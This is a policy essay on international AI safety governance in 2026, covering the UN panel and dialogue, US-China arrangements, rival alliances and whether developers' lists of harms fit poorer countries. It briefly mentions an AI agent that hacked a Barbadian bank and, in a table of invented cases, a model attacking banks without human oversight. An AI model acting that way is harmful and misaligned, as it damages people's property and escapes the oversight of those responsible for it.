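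The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence's *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes the panel's mandate as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". In July, the two chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that a brief from the panel on 22 November highlighted the value of countries testing AI in their own languages to find out where it is unsafe. This is closer to what a Nigerian health official might want, and she can cite the brief when she asks for a test, although developers can ignore it.

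The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva in July 2026. Delegations came from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said 111 of those countries had never taken part in a discussion on AI before. The United States sent only working-level officials.

More than 1,500 written submissions had come in beforehand. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most others put safety first. The chairs' summary accordingly covers computing power, data and skills at length. Poorer countries therefore seem to have influenced the agenda, but mainly by asking for access to AI and help using it.

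Danish's paper has similar priorities. He works for the South Centre, a think tank set up by developing countries, and wants the panel to study AI's economic effects, unequal access to AI and its benefits, and the confusing number of international forums. He argues that having so many forums has pushed developing countries' concerns aside, which is plausible because a small ministry can't send experts to all of them. But he doesn't ask for safety tests in local languages, which would cost less than most of what he requests.

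At a special summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November, Guterres called on governments to begin talks on a common framework for managing AI risks. It would include shared approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent evaluation of advanced models, as well as help for countries that need it. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that he wanted governments to finish the framework within a year. The next day he told the Security Council that companies must be accountable too, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

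The deadline looks optimistic because Guterres leaves office at the end of December and the Global Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. But political interest is high. At the General Assembly in September, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

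Building on existing documents would be quicker, saving years of negotiation. In *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, and Finlay (2026) propose a common UN baseline drawn from the Seoul commitments, the G7's code of conduct, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and several other texts. But negotiators who relied mainly on the Seoul commitments would adopt the developers' view of which harms matter, so poorer countries would need to check that list of harms before accepting it.

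### Washington, Beijing and their partners

About 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers is in the United States and 15% is in China, according to the UN panel. The two governments discuss AI safety without other countries present. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting incidents, Axios reported. Trump and Xi Jinping talked about AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to the columnist Catherine Thorbecke. An agreement between the two countries could affect nearly every leading developer, and officials in Nigeria or Brazil would probably first learn of it from news reports.

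China has also founded an organisation that other countries can join, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July. The founders include Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) adds Brazil and counts ten African members. Seven more countries signed on 31 July, including Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam, according to Fudan University (2026).

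Some of the experts convened by Tanner and colleagues dismissed the organisation as being for show, with few African participants and no clear commitments. The criticism about African participation is hard to reconcile with the fact that more than a third of the founders are African. The criticism about commitments is fairer, since the organisation has not yet set any safety requirements for developers.

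The American counterpart, Pax Silica, deals mainly with supply chains for chips, AI and rare minerals. It had 24 signatories by the end of June, including Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama. Many wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American models, because the US government had held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. Kazakhstan has joined both organisations, so governments don't have to choose between them.

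### Whose harms count as safety risks?

Developers usually test a model for a set list of harms. African researchers argue that a model can pass every test based on a list from California and still be dangerous in Africa. The Hausa answers that recommended toxic local products are an example. One response is AfriGuard's list of harms, which draws partly on African work on AI policy.

Other African writers want the continent to have its own evaluators. In B&FT's *Who will decide whether AI is safe for Africa?* (2026), Paulette Watson argues that African governments and businesses need the skills to assess the systems they increasingly depend on. TechCabal's sponsored article *Why Africa cannot afford to import its AI governance frameworks* (2026) makes a related argument for African companies expanding their use of AI.

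The usual reply is that everyone shares catastrophic risks. A virus designed with AI's help would reach Lagos as well as London, and Nigeria has fewer hospital beds than Britain. An interviewer asked Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, about an AI agent that hacked a Barbadian bank. She agreed that the developer should have to pay for such an attack. She also wanted the power to cut off a model in an emergency, as "a condition of the sale". Barbados can't stop a developer in San Francisco from building a dangerous model, so it has a strong interest in American laws that might.

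The table applies two of the documents to five invented cases.

| Case | A catastrophic risk under SB 53? | Within the Paris Call's named priorities? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A model gives expert help with a virus that kills thousands | Yes | Yes |
| A model attacks Barbadian banks without human oversight | Yes, if the damage is large enough | Yes |
| Wrong malaria doses in Hausa kill 100 people, one at a time | No | No |
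| A militia uses a chatbot to write posts in Tigrinya calling for a massacre | No, because people direct the model | No |
| Criminals use a chatbot to pose as a UN charity | No | No |

The first two cases could hurt people in any country, so poorer countries have good reason to support these rules. But this doesn't justify leaving out the other three. A large developer can afford to test for all five, though cost is a better excuse for a small company. Diplomats do have to choose, because they can press for only a few changes in any negotiation.

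Some critics want a much broader definition of AI safety. The Elders, a group of former political leaders, want it to include AI's social, political and economic effects. In the *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), published by the Association for Progressive Communications, two civil society coalitions asked the UN for an approach led by the Global South and based on rights and development. These concerns are legitimate, but a developer can't easily test a model for its effect on a country's economy. The New Delhi declaration shows the risk of 86 governments trying to agree on something broad. A shorter list of additions, such as dangerous medical advice and incitement to violence in the languages a model supports, would be easier to test and enforce.

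### Three accounts of who shapes the norms

On one account, a few companies and governments set the norms and everyone else receives them. The lists of harms in OpenAI's framework, California's law and the Paris Call mostly fit this account, since all three concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and AI that people can't control. Poorer countries signed some of these texts and advised on the science behind others, but the lists still left out everyday harms. The American hold on Fable 5 also supports this account, because other governments could only ask for reassurance.

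The first account does not explain language testing as well. A second account gives more credit to large adopters such as India and Brazil, and India is the best evidence for it. Developers promised in New Delhi to test in more languages, which matters much more to India than to the United States. The Frontier Model Forum's guidance covers multilingual tests for weapons and advanced cyberattacks, so India has helped to change which languages developers use when they test for harm, but it has not yet changed the kinds of harm they test for.

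The evidence of Brazil's influence is weaker. It won an exception for rival chatbots on WhatsApp, but that was a competition case. It has also attended the G7 as a guest and helped to found China's organisation, but neither has had an obvious effect on what developers test.

The third account is that American and Chinese suppliers carry different norms into the countries that buy from them. policycn's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* describes diverging paths, with China's based on open models and development and America's on export controls. The clearest difference is in political speech. Under a Chinese standard for public chatbots, developers must test at least 2,000 questions, and content that violates "core socialist values" counts as a safety risk. Models must refuse at least 95% of the questions on a forbidden list, and may refuse no more than 5% of those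 on a list they should answer.

The standard applies to services in China, but it can also affect users abroad. DeepSeek's chatbot, for example, has avoided their questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings. A Kenyan school that used the chatbot as a history tutor would get the same Chinese political restrictions. A school with the skills to retrain an open-weight version could remove many of them, as Perplexity did with a DeepSeek model in 2025.

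The suppliers differ much less on other harms. Participants at Tanner and colleagues' meeting said that risk categories from international safety reports also appear in Chinese AI law, and that several companies were already mixing American and Chinese models. Neither the American state laws nor the Chinese standard requires a safety test in Hausa. A Nigerian buyer can therefore choose between two sets of political limits, but won't get properly tested malaria advice just by switching from one country's models to the other's.

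Premise 5 is that richer countries and developers set the norms and that early adoption fixes this pattern. The first half is largely right about which harms count and about rules that carry penalties, though China is an exception to the part about richer countries. The second half has much less support. Whether a country has a seat in the bodies that set norms doesn't closely follow how widely its people use AI. Kenya was a founding member of the institute network and Jordan was not, although Microsoft estimates that a much larger share of people use AI in Jordan. India's many users probably helped it get a promise from developers, but it also had the diplomatic influence to host the summit and a specific request to make.
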